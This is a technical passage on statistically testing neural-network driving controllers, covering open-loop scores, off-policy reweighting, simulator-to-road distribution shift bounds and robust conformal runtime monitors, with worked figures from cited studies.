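Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, raised two other objections to the design of these comparisons. The correct steering angles came from an autopilot, which followed its own path and received different images than the network did. The comparisons also averaged the error over the whole scenario, so many uneventful frames could hide a few with large errors.

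They therefore looked only at the three seconds before a car left the track. For each of those frames, they found the most similar image in the training data and treated the human driver's steering angle for that image as correct. They tested two networks on a small radio-controlled car on a track 11 m long and 52 cm wide, and in a simulation of the car and track. For each network in each setting, they used 18 runs in which corrupted images (with added fog or blur, for example) had caused a failure and 18 runs without a failure.

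The two kinds of test now agreed in 94% and 100% of the simulated runs and in 83% and 86% of the physical ones. When Stocco and colleagues scored whole simulated runs, as the earlier study had, the open-loop test missed 11 of 18 failures for one network and 9 of 18 for the other. Most disagreements on the physical car were false alarms. In one, the human driver had corrected the car's course after a bend, while the network steered almost straight. The difference produced a large error score but was harmless.

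Their result is compatible with the earlier ones because the frames came from drives that the network itself had steered. The researchers had to let the car fail before they knew which three seconds to examine. Large steering errors preceded the failures, which helps in finding their cause. A team that has only someone else's recordings can't select those frames, so the high agreement doesn't mean such a team could skip the drives. The failures also came from corrupted images, which can disrupt the steering immediately, so the experiment provides less evidence about small errors that build up slowly.

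### Recent open-loop scores

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) used longer and more varied CARLA routes than Codevilla and colleagues and found an even weaker relationship between open-loop error and driving performance. To improve the score, they suggest giving more weight to frames where the network's output is uncertain. They estimate this uncertainty by running the network several times on the same image, with some neurons randomly switched off, and measuring how much the outputs vary. The weighting improved the correlation by more than 13% compared with earlier scores, and by more on a small physical car.

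Other scores use a short prediction of what would happen instead of a comparison with an expert. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, checks a planned four-second path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. The other vehicles move as they did in the recording, whatever the planner does. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results and found eight driving systems with both a NAVSIM score and a closed-loop score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. For plain distance from the expert's path, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, but the values printed in the paper give −0.14. With so few systems, neither −0.36 nor −0.14 is distinguishable from zero.

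A correlation of 0.90 is high, but with only eight systems, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. SafeDrive, one of the exceptions, had the best collision score but ranked third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the Bench2Drive scoring rules they used exclude those penalties from the driving score, so the cause remains unclear.

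Even a perfect rank correlation would only put the systems in order, without showing whether the best one violates its specification in 0.1% or 10% of drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls NAVSIM-style scores proxy evidence that can't replace closed-loop interaction. It adds that Bench2Drive scores remain tied to the situations CARLA produces. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) cites evidence that networks given target points along the route learn to steer towards the next point as a shortcut, so a good closed-loop score may partly reflect the quality of the points.

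### Reweighting recorded drives

Off-policy evaluation can use drives recorded under an old controller to estimate how a new one would perform, without running the new one, if the old controller chose its actions at random with known probabilities. It works like the importance sampling described earlier, except that the actions rather than the disturbances come from a different distribution.

Let $b(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the old controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ the same for the new one. The probability of a whole drive is a product of the probabilities of its start, its actions and the car's responses. The start and the responses have the same probabilities under both controllers, so they cancel when we divide one product by the other. Only the actions remain:

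$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{drive } i \text{ violates}]\ \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

If the old controller steered left at some point with 50% probability and the new one would do so with 80% probability, a drive that went left there counts 1.6 times and one that went right counts 0.4 times. The estimate doesn't require the car's equations of motion, and it is correct on average provided that the old controller could have taken every action the new one might take and that the recordings contain everything the two controllers react to.

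The trouble is the product. Suppose both controllers add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees to their steering, and their outputs before the noise always differ by 0.2 degrees. Over $H$ steps, the uneven weights reduce $N$ recorded drives to the equivalent of about

$$N\,e^{-H\,(0.2/2)^2}$$

drives under the new controller. At 20 steps a second, 1,000 recordings of one second are still worth about 820. For recordings of 30 seconds the figure is 2.5, because a handful of drives carry nearly all the weight. With a difference of 0.4 degrees, a team would need about 26 billion recordings for the equivalent of a single drive.

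A guaranteed bound is even harder to get than an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality needs an upper limit on the weights, and even a ratio of at most 1.1 per step would give a limit of about $7\times10^{24}$ after 600 steps. Aich and colleagues note that off-policy methods have high variance in complex settings and that researchers have yet to adapt them to environments like CARLA.

The method fails when both networks are deterministic. The old network had only one possible output in each state, and the new one would almost always output something slightly different. All recorded actions then have zero probability under the new network, so every weight is zero and so is the estimated violation probability, which a careless analyst could mistake for a perfect result.

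The steering noise in the 2022 CARLA study would provide some overlap if the recordings included the steering input after the noise was added. But the drives last for hundreds of steps, so the importance weights would still become extremely large unless the two networks were almost identical.

### After a controller has changed

Drives recorded under an old controller remain good evidence about a new one if the new controller would have steered the same way throughout. Suppose a team adds a rule that takes over when the car is more than 2 m off the path and otherwise leaves the network in control. In 1,000 recorded drives without a violation, the car went beyond 2 m in five. With the same start and the same noise, the other 995 would have been identical under the new rule. The team can count the five as violations, which raises the upper bound at 99% confidence from 0.46% to 1.3%. Alternatively,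 it can rerun those five under the new rule with the same random numbers, and if there are no violations, the bound stays at 0.46%. Both methods work only if the team designed the rule without looking at these drives.

This shortcut doesn't normally work for a retrained network, because retraining changes the output at least slightly in practically every state. Small changes in output may leave the violation rate almost unchanged, but the results from Codevilla and colleagues show that a similar open-loop error isn't enough to assume this. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys methods that train a driving network further after it has learned from recordings. It similarly treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, because the further training is meant to improve closed-loop behaviour.

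A retrained controller therefore needs new drives, with the new network steering. The same applies to smaller changes that alter its output, such as storing the weights with fewer digits or running the network less often. Changes in the car or the road raise the same problem even if the network stays the same. For a lane keeper in CARLA, one computer can run the 919 clean drives needed for a bound of 0.5% at 99% confidence in less than eight hours, at 30 seconds per drive.

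The specification and test plan can carry over from the old version. Running both versions with the same starts and noise also makes the comparison fairer, because neither can get an easier set of drives by luck. The final bound still needs starts that developers haven't used to improve the network.

The team can keep a runtime monitor's predictor but has to recompute the error bound $C$ from new calibration drives, because the retrained network may drive in ways that are harder to predict.

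## Differences between the simulator and the road

Testing the finished network in closed loop avoids the errors that come from using another controller's recordings. Moving the controller from a simulated car to a real one still causes a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the test data and the distribution in use. The bounds from the CARLA study apply to drives in CARLA, and the same controller may violate its specification more or less often on a real road.

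### What a simulated lane leaves out

The bicycle model assumes that each wheel moves exactly in the direction it points. Real tyres slip sideways, and their grip has a limit. A turn with a radius of 15 m requires a sideways acceleration of 2.1 m/s² at 20 km/h and 8.2 m/s² at 40 km/h. Dry asphalt allows roughly 8 m/s² and ice roughly 1 m/s². CARLA models tyres in more detail, but its results still depend on its friction settings.

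Steering commands also take time to act in a real car. Suppose a controller in the bicycle model steers in proportion to the cross-track and orientation errors, and returns the car to the path in about five seconds with hardly any overshoot. It tolerates a delay of up to 0.74 s before the car swings from side to side with growing amplitude. With gains that return the car in one second, the limit is only 0.15 s. The second controller would therefore look better in a simulator without delay, but it is more likely to fail in a real car.

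A camera-based controller has to cope with low sun, rain on the lens, reflections on wet asphalt, and markings that are worn or contradict each other. Some road shapes may also be missing from the simulator. The CARLA study used only one double turn, so it did not include a motorway exit where one lane marking splits into two.

Tyre slip and delay usually change every drive a little, while glare or a missing marking severely affects a few drives and leaves the rest unchanged. A method that handles one kind of difference well may be nearly useless for the other.

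### Adding the distance to the bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If $p_{\text{sim}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{road}}(x)$ are the probability densities of a trajectory $x$ in the simulator and on the road, it equals

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\int |p_{\text{road}}(x)-p_{\text{sim}}(x)|\,dx .$$

Let $V$ be the set of all trajectories that violate the specification. Then

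$$P_{\text{road}}(V)-P_{\text{sim}}(V)=\int_V (p_{\text{road}}-p_{\text{sim}})\,dx\;\le\int_{p_{\text{road}}>p_{\text{sim}}}(p_{\text{road}}-p_{\text{sim}})\,dx=\mathrm{TV}.$$

The inequality holds because the integral on the right includes every trajectory that is more likely on the road and leaves out all the others. The last step holds because both densities integrate to 1, so the road's excess in one region equals its shortfall in the rest, and each makes up half of the total difference. The result is

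$$P_{\text{road}}(V)\le P_{\text{sim}}(V)+\mathrm{TV}.$$

If the violation probability in simulation is at most 0.5%, a distance of 0.01 raises the bound to 1.5%, and a distance of 0.05 raises it to 5.5%. A small shift in starting position can produce a distance of 0.05. The CARLA study started its cars between 1 m left and 1 m right of the path. If drivers on the road start 10 cm further to the right on average, with the same spread, 5% of their starts lie outside the simulated range. The bound rises by the full 5 percentage points because all of those drives could fail.

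A harmless difference can produce an even larger total variation distance. Suppose the steering noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees at each step, and the real car's wheels point 0.2 degrees further left than the simulator assumes. The slower of the two controllers above would then run about 4 cm to one side. But if the recordings are detailed enough to reveal the steering, the distance for a 30-second drive at 20 steps a second is 0.78, because the small discrepancies over 600 steps together give strong evidence of whether a recording came from the simulator or the real car. Tyre slip can raise the distance to 1 if simulated drives obey one exact equation of motion and real drives another, because no recording then fits both.

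Other measures of distance make better use of the fact that violations are rare. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_f=\int f\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{road}}(x)}{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}\right)p_{\text{sim}}(x)\,dx ,$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(z)=\frac12|z-1|$ gives the total variation distance. Choosing $f(z)=(z-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence $\chi^2$, for which the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality yields

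$$P_{\text{road}}(V)\le P_{\text{sim}}(V)+\sqrt{\chi^2\,P_{\text{sim}}(V)\,(1-P_{\text{sim}}(V))}.$$

With a simulated violation probability of 0.5% and $\chi^2=0.05$, the bound for the road is 2.1%. The same $\chi^2$ allows a total variation distance of up to 0.11, which would give a bound of 11.7%. The 2.1% bound assumes that nothing happens on the road that is impossible in the simulator. This assumption is hard to defend for a simulator without glare or worn lane markings.

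### Comparing scores instead of whole drives

The specification may depend only on the cross-track error, in which case the simulator doesn't have to reproduce every detail of a drive. A team can reduce each drive to one score, such as its robustness or a monitor's prediction error, and compare the distributions of that score in the simulator and on the road. Every event about the score, such as "the robustness is below zero", is also an event about the whole trajectory. The largest difference in probability over score events therefore can't exceed the largest difference over all trajectory events, a result called the data processing inequality.

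Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, give an example of a large reduction. They added independent noise to the altitude of one simulated F-16 fighter flight at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. Over the 105 steps of their specification, the total variation distance between the two kinds of flight is about 0.74, while the distance they measured between the monitor's prediction errors was at most 0.142.

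The distance is smallest when each drive is reduced to pass or fail. It then equals the difference between the violation rates in the simulator and on the road, and the inequality above becomes trivial. To measure that distance, a team would have to measure the violation rate on the road, which is what it wanted to know.

### A correction for conformal prediction

The runtime monitor for the CARLA cars subtracts an error bound $C$ from the predicted robustness and calculates $C$ by ranking the errors from calibration drives. If those drives come from a simulator and the monitored car is real, the ranking no longer justifies $C$ because the real car's errors come from a different distribution. Zhao and colleagues correct for this difference with robust conformal prediction, which Maxime Cauchois and colleagues introduced in 2020.

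The general method uses a function $g(\beta)$, the lowest probability that an event can have on the road if its probability in the calibration distribution is $\beta$. For a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$, this is $\beta-\varepsilon$, or zero if the difference is negative. An error bound that has to hold with probability $1-\delta$ on the road must therefore hold with probability $1-\delta+\varepsilon$ in the simulator. With $k$ calibration drives, $C$ becomes the error with rank

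$$p=\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)\rceil .$$

The rank can't exceed $k$, which limits the shift that the method can handle:

$$(k+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)\le k\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon\le\delta-\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The CARLA experiment uses 200 calibration drives and $\delta=0.05$, so the limit is $0.05-1/201$, or about 0.045. The table shows how the correction changes the bound as the shift grows.

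| Distance $\varepsilon$ | Which of 200 sorted errors becomes $C$ | Fewest calibration drives for a finite $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191st | 19 |
| 0.02 | 195th | 33 |
| 0.04 | 199th | 99 |
| 0.045 | 200th | 199 |
| 0.05 or more | none | no number is enough |

If the distance between the simulator and the road is 0.05, one road drive in twenty may be of a kind that never occurs in the simulator, and the error on those drives can be any size. Those drives alone can use up the whole error allowance, so more simulated data can't help.

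The indirect method bounds the prediction error at each future step separately, and it originally split the allowance over all the steps. With 200 steps, it could tolerate a distance of less than 0.00025. Zhao and colleagues divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step, taken from separate training data, and keep only the largest ratio in each drive. This gives one score per drive, so the allowance no longer has to be split, and the limit on the distance for 200 calibration drives is again 0.045.

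### Tests with and without the correction

Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on the F-16 and on a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector. In their 2025 extension, they added a simulated swarm of drones flying between obstacles. The table lists the shifts they created and the distances they measured between the resulting scores.

| System | Change between calibration and test | Measured distance |
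|---|---|---|
| F-16 altitude | noise of 3.5 feet instead of 3 | 0.142 |
| Robot arm, direct method | box starts 1 cm further along each of two axes | 0.051 |
| Robot arm, indirect methods | the same | 0.076 |
| One drone in a swarm of five | reference speed of 5.9 instead of 6 | 0.172 |
| Communication in swarms of 5, 7 and 10 | the same | 0.140, 0.077, 0.145 |

The target in all these tests was an error bound that holds in 80% of runs. On the F-16, the direct method reached 80% only with the correction. For one drone, the corrected direct method's results were centred above 80%, and for the swarm of five, the uncorrected version fell below 80%. The indirect methods exceeded the target even without the correction because their bounds were already too conservative.

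A smaller comparison used a target of 70%, a distance of 0.217 and three kinds of prediction network. The corrected bounds held in 78, 69 and 87 of 100 test runs. The result of 69 is within sampling error of the target.

The experiments support the theorem, but they also show that a small shift can make a strict guarantee useless. Every distance in the table is above 0.05, so with the CARLA monitor's target of 95%, the correction would have produced an infinite error bound in all of these tests, even the one where the drones' reference speed changed by less than 2%. The robot-arm test left out every run in which the arm failed to place the box, so it can't show what happens when a shift causes such failures.

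The measured distances are uncertain. For the robot arm, the researchers estimated smooth density curves from 800 runs of each kind and computed the area between them. Two samples of 800 runs from the same distribution, sorted into ten equally likely bins, would show an apparent distance of about 0.06 on average by chance alone. Smoothing reduces this effect but can also obscure a real difference. The value of 0.051 is an estimate without a confidence level, although the theorem requires an upper limit. In the extension, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that $\varepsilon$ is often not known exactly and treat it as a parameter for making the monitor more cautious.

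### Pairing each simulated drive with a real one

The total variation distance penalises a steering offset of 0.2 degrees as if the car might do anything. Cleaveland and colleagues instead measure how far apart the two cars drive. They imagine running both systems with the same start and the same random disturbances. Suppose that the cross-track errors of the simulated car, $c_e$, and the real car, $\bar c_e$, never differ by more than $\Delta$. At every instant, the margin to the 2.25 m limit then differs by at most $\Delta$, and so does the smallest margin of the drive:

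$$\min_t\,(2.25-|\bar c_e(t)|)\;\ge\;\min_t\,(2.25-|c_e(t)|)-\Delta .$$

Each drive's robustness falls by at most $\Delta$, so the mean, VaR and CVaR of the negated robustness rise by at most $\Delta$. Cleaveland and colleagues call this increase the risk verification gap. Their theorem covers any STL specification that applies negation only to individual predicates.

In the CARLA study, the full-state imitation controller had a bound of −0.17 m on VaR at level 0.85 for the whole drive. This result would also hold on any road where the real car stays within 17 cm of the simulated car. For the drive after the first ten seconds, the barrier controller's bound was −0.94 m, so its result would hold for differences of up to 94 cm. The ranking of two controllers also holds if their risks differ by at least $2\Delta$, since one risk may rise by $\Delta$ while the other falls by $\Delta$.

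A guaranteed value of $\Delta$ is hard to obtain. One way is to bound how fast small differences can grow in each part of the loop and multiply these growth factors. If the difference can grow by 5% per step and each step adds 1 mm, the limit is 2.6 m after 100 steps and 346 m after 200. If the controller shrinks any existing difference by 10% per step, with the same 1 mm added, the difference never exceeds 1 cm, however long the drive. A well-designed lane keeper should shrink differences because it steers both cars towards the same path, but for a neural network this still has to be proved.

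### A racing car and an underwater vehicle

Cleaveland and colleagues trained six networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through a hallway with a right-angle turn. The networks received 21 distance readings from a LiDAR, a sensor that uses laser beams. Real beams sometimes bounce off shiny surfaces, which makes the wall appear much further away, but the training simulator did not include these reflections. For the tests, the researchers added one sensor model that drops five random beams in each drive and another trained on real LiDAR recordings to reproduce the sensor's faults.

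Each network ran 50,000 times with each sensor model. The table gives upper bounds on VaR at level 0.9 with 95% confidence. A negative value means that at least 90% of drives kept the required distance from the walls. The last column gives the bound for the learned sensor, calculated from the lost-beam results and 5,000 paired drives.

| Network | Ideal sensor | Lost beams | Learned sensor | Bound from paired drives |
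|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 | 2.02 |
| 2 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 | 1.83 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 | 1.57 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 1.59 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.81 |

All six networks pass with the ideal sensor and fail with both the lost-beam and learned sensor models. Network 1 has the lowest risk with the ideal sensor, narrowly below network 4, but the highest with the learned sensor, so a team that chose in the training simulator would have picked the wrong network. Network 6 has the second-highest risk with the ideal sensor and the lowest with the learned sensor. The crude lost-beam model would have been a better guide, since it gives networks 4, 6 and 5 the lowest risks.

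The bounds from paired drives are correct and identify the two best networks, but they are 12 to 21 times as high as the risks they are meant to predict. One likely reason is that the calculation compares the cars' whole states, so a car running half a second behind the car it is paired with counts as far away from it, even if both keep the same distance from the wall. For a lane keeper, comparing only the cross-track errors would avoid this.

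These bounds also add VaRs, but the VaR of a sum can exceed the sum of the VaRs. When the difference between paired drives is random, Cleaveland and colleagues add its risk to the simulated risk, and their theorem requires a measure such as CVaR, for which the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. Adding the two VaRs at level 0.95 gives a valid bound on the total's VaR at level 0.9, because the total can exceed their sum only if at least one part exceeds its own 0.95-level VaR, which happens in at most 10% of drives.

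The second case study used an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The researchers trained four networks on a simplified model and compared 5,000 runs of that model with 300 runs in a detailed physics simulator. The ranking carried over much better than in the first case study. The same two networks had the lowest risk in both, though in reverse order, and the same network was worst. That network's VaR rose from −1.9 to 5.1, so it passed in the simplified model and failed in the detailed one. The bounds from paired runs were positive for all four networks, so they could not confirm the result for any of the three that passed in the detailed simulator.

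The VaR figures for the detailed simulator are best read as estimates. With 300 runs, the paper's formula requires the 106th percentile of the costs, which doesn't exist, so it gives no finite bound. The finite bounds at level 0.95 in the CARLA study have the same problem.

Cleaveland and colleagues used real LiDAR recordings to check the learned sensor model, but no network steered a real vehicle in either comparison. They fed recorded and simulated readings to each network and compared the resulting steering commands using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For all six networks, the learned sensor came closest to the recordings, with distances of 0.9 to 2.4, compared with 2.0 to 7.6 for the ideal sensor. For network 5, the commands from the learned sensor and the recordings still looked quite different.

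Comparing steering commands is a sensible way to validate a simulated sensor because it ignores differences that don't affect the steering. The test is also open-loop, and it used only the first three seconds of each recording, on the straight part of the hallway. It compared the overall mix of commands instead of the commands at matching positions. A sensor model could therefore pass and still cause steering errors in the turn.

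### A gap that depends on the state

A single $\Delta$ for the whole drive ignores that a simulator may be accurate on a straight road and poor in a sharp turn. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound the error of a simple mathematical model separately for each state $x$ and input $u$. Let $a_i$ be the model's prediction for the $i$-th state variable after one step, and $b_i$ the average outcome of the same step in a detailed simulator with random disturbances. The simulation-gap function $\gamma_i$ then satisfies

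$$|b_i-a_i|\le\gamma_i(x,u).$$

For a lane keeper, $\gamma$ could be small for gentle steering and grow as the steering gets sharper and the tyres begin to slip. An engineer can then design or check a controller with the simple model and treat the gap as a disturbance of limited size, as in exact reachability analysis.

The method for finding $\gamma$ adapts the scenario approach used for the barrier certificates. It runs both systems for one step from each sampled state with every possible input, repeating the simulator's step to average out the noise. An optimiser then finds the smallest function that is at least as large as every observed gap between the two systems.

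An earlier version of the function assumed that the simulator was deterministic. Sangeerth and colleagues tested a controller designed with that version on a small wheeled robot in a simulator with random disturbances. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The new function accounts for the average effect of the disturbances, but a single step can still deviate from that average by more than $\gamma$. A guarantee for individual drives therefore also needs a bound on the remaining noise.

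The proof has the same weakness as the lane-keeping certificate by Salamati and colleagues, because it bounds the chance of a poor average at only one combination of state and input. Dividing the error allowance among the combinations would fix this but would require many more repetitions.

The paper examines the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, and assumes that the simulator closely resembles reality. Measuring the same function on a real car would take 200 million steps, with 100 repetitions for every combination of 20 steering angles and ten values for each of five state variables. For each step, somebody would have to put the car into a specified state at a specified speed.

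### How many road drives it takes to measure the shift

All these methods require a value for the difference between simulator and road, which must be estimated from road data. Suppose that 0.5% of road drives contain a fault that the simulator lacks, and that the other 99.5% follow the simulated distribution. The total variation distance is then 0.005. The chance that $n$ road drives include no such fault is $0.995^n$, and without one the recordings cannot be used to tell the road from the simulator. A team that wants to rule out a distance this large with 99% confidence therefore needs at least 919 road drives. But 919 road drives without a violation would bound the violation probability on the road at 0.5% with the same confidence, without a simulator.

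The same problem affects the corrected monitor. The robot-arm study used 800 runs from the new distribution to estimate the shift. With 19 drives from the new distribution, a team could calibrate an ordinary monitor at 95% without the correction. The correction is most useful when there are no suitable road drives, but then the team has to assume a value for $\varepsilon$ because it has no drives from which to estimate it.

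An engineer can pair trajectories from two simulated models by replaying the same random numbers in both, but can't repeat a gust of wind or a patch of glare on a road. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that exact pairs may be impossible when one of the systems is real, and that anyone who has the real trajectories could calculate the real risk directly from them.

Even a large set of road drives covers only the conditions in which it was recorded. If all the drives took place in summer, the measured distance between the simulator and the road applies only to summer roads. The simulator and the road data may then agree perfectly because both lack snow. A rare condition can also be missing by chance. If worn markings affect one drive in 200, there is a 22% chance that 300 road drives include none.

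### Margins, road data and restricted use

One practical response is to require more in simulation than on the road. A team could test against a limit of 1.75 m instead of 2.25 m, which leaves a margin $m$ of 0.5 m. A real drive can then break the 2.25 m limit only if its simulated twin breaks the stricter one or if the two cars drift more than 0.5 m apart, so

$$P_{\text{road}}(V)\le P_{\text{sim}}(\text{peak error}>2.25-m)+P(\text{difference}>m).$$

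This bound holds for any pairing of drives from the two distributions. With $m=0$ and the best possible pairing, the last term is at most the total variation distance, which is the smallest achievable probability that paired drives differ at all. With a positive margin, small differences don't count, so the steering offset that produced a distance of 0.78 would hardly matter. If 0.5% of simulated drives exceed 1.75 m and 1% of pairs differ by more than the margin, the bound for the road is 1.5%. The margin doesn't help when the car loses sight of the lane, because the difference can then exceed any margin that fits on the road.

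Road drives can also update an estimate that starts from simulation. Suppose a team has 1,000 simulated drives and 200 road drives, all without violations. With a prior that treats all violation rates as equally likely, the road drives alone give a 95% upper limit of 1.5% on the violation rate. If the team counts each simulated drive as a tenth of a road drive, the limit falls to 1.0%. At full weight, it would be 0.25%. The data don't determine the weight, so the team must choose it based on how far it trusts its simulator. This choice matters less as road drives accumulate. Peper and colleagues use similar reasoning when they check whether a camera system in a new environment still fits the old error intervals.

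The remaining option is to restrict where the controller may operate, for example to dry roads in daylight, on surveyed routes and at no more than 20 km/h. This excludes many of the conditions that the simulator reproduces badly, but the car must detect when it leaves the permitted conditions. If a share $s$ of its drives takes place outside them undetected, those drives add at most $s$ to the violation probability. An undetected share of 1% would raise a bound of 0.5% to 1.5%. Differences in tyres, delay and camera images remain within the permitted conditions, but road tests become more manageable. A team that allows only one speed range and dry daylight can use all its road drives for a single bound instead of dividing them among groups.
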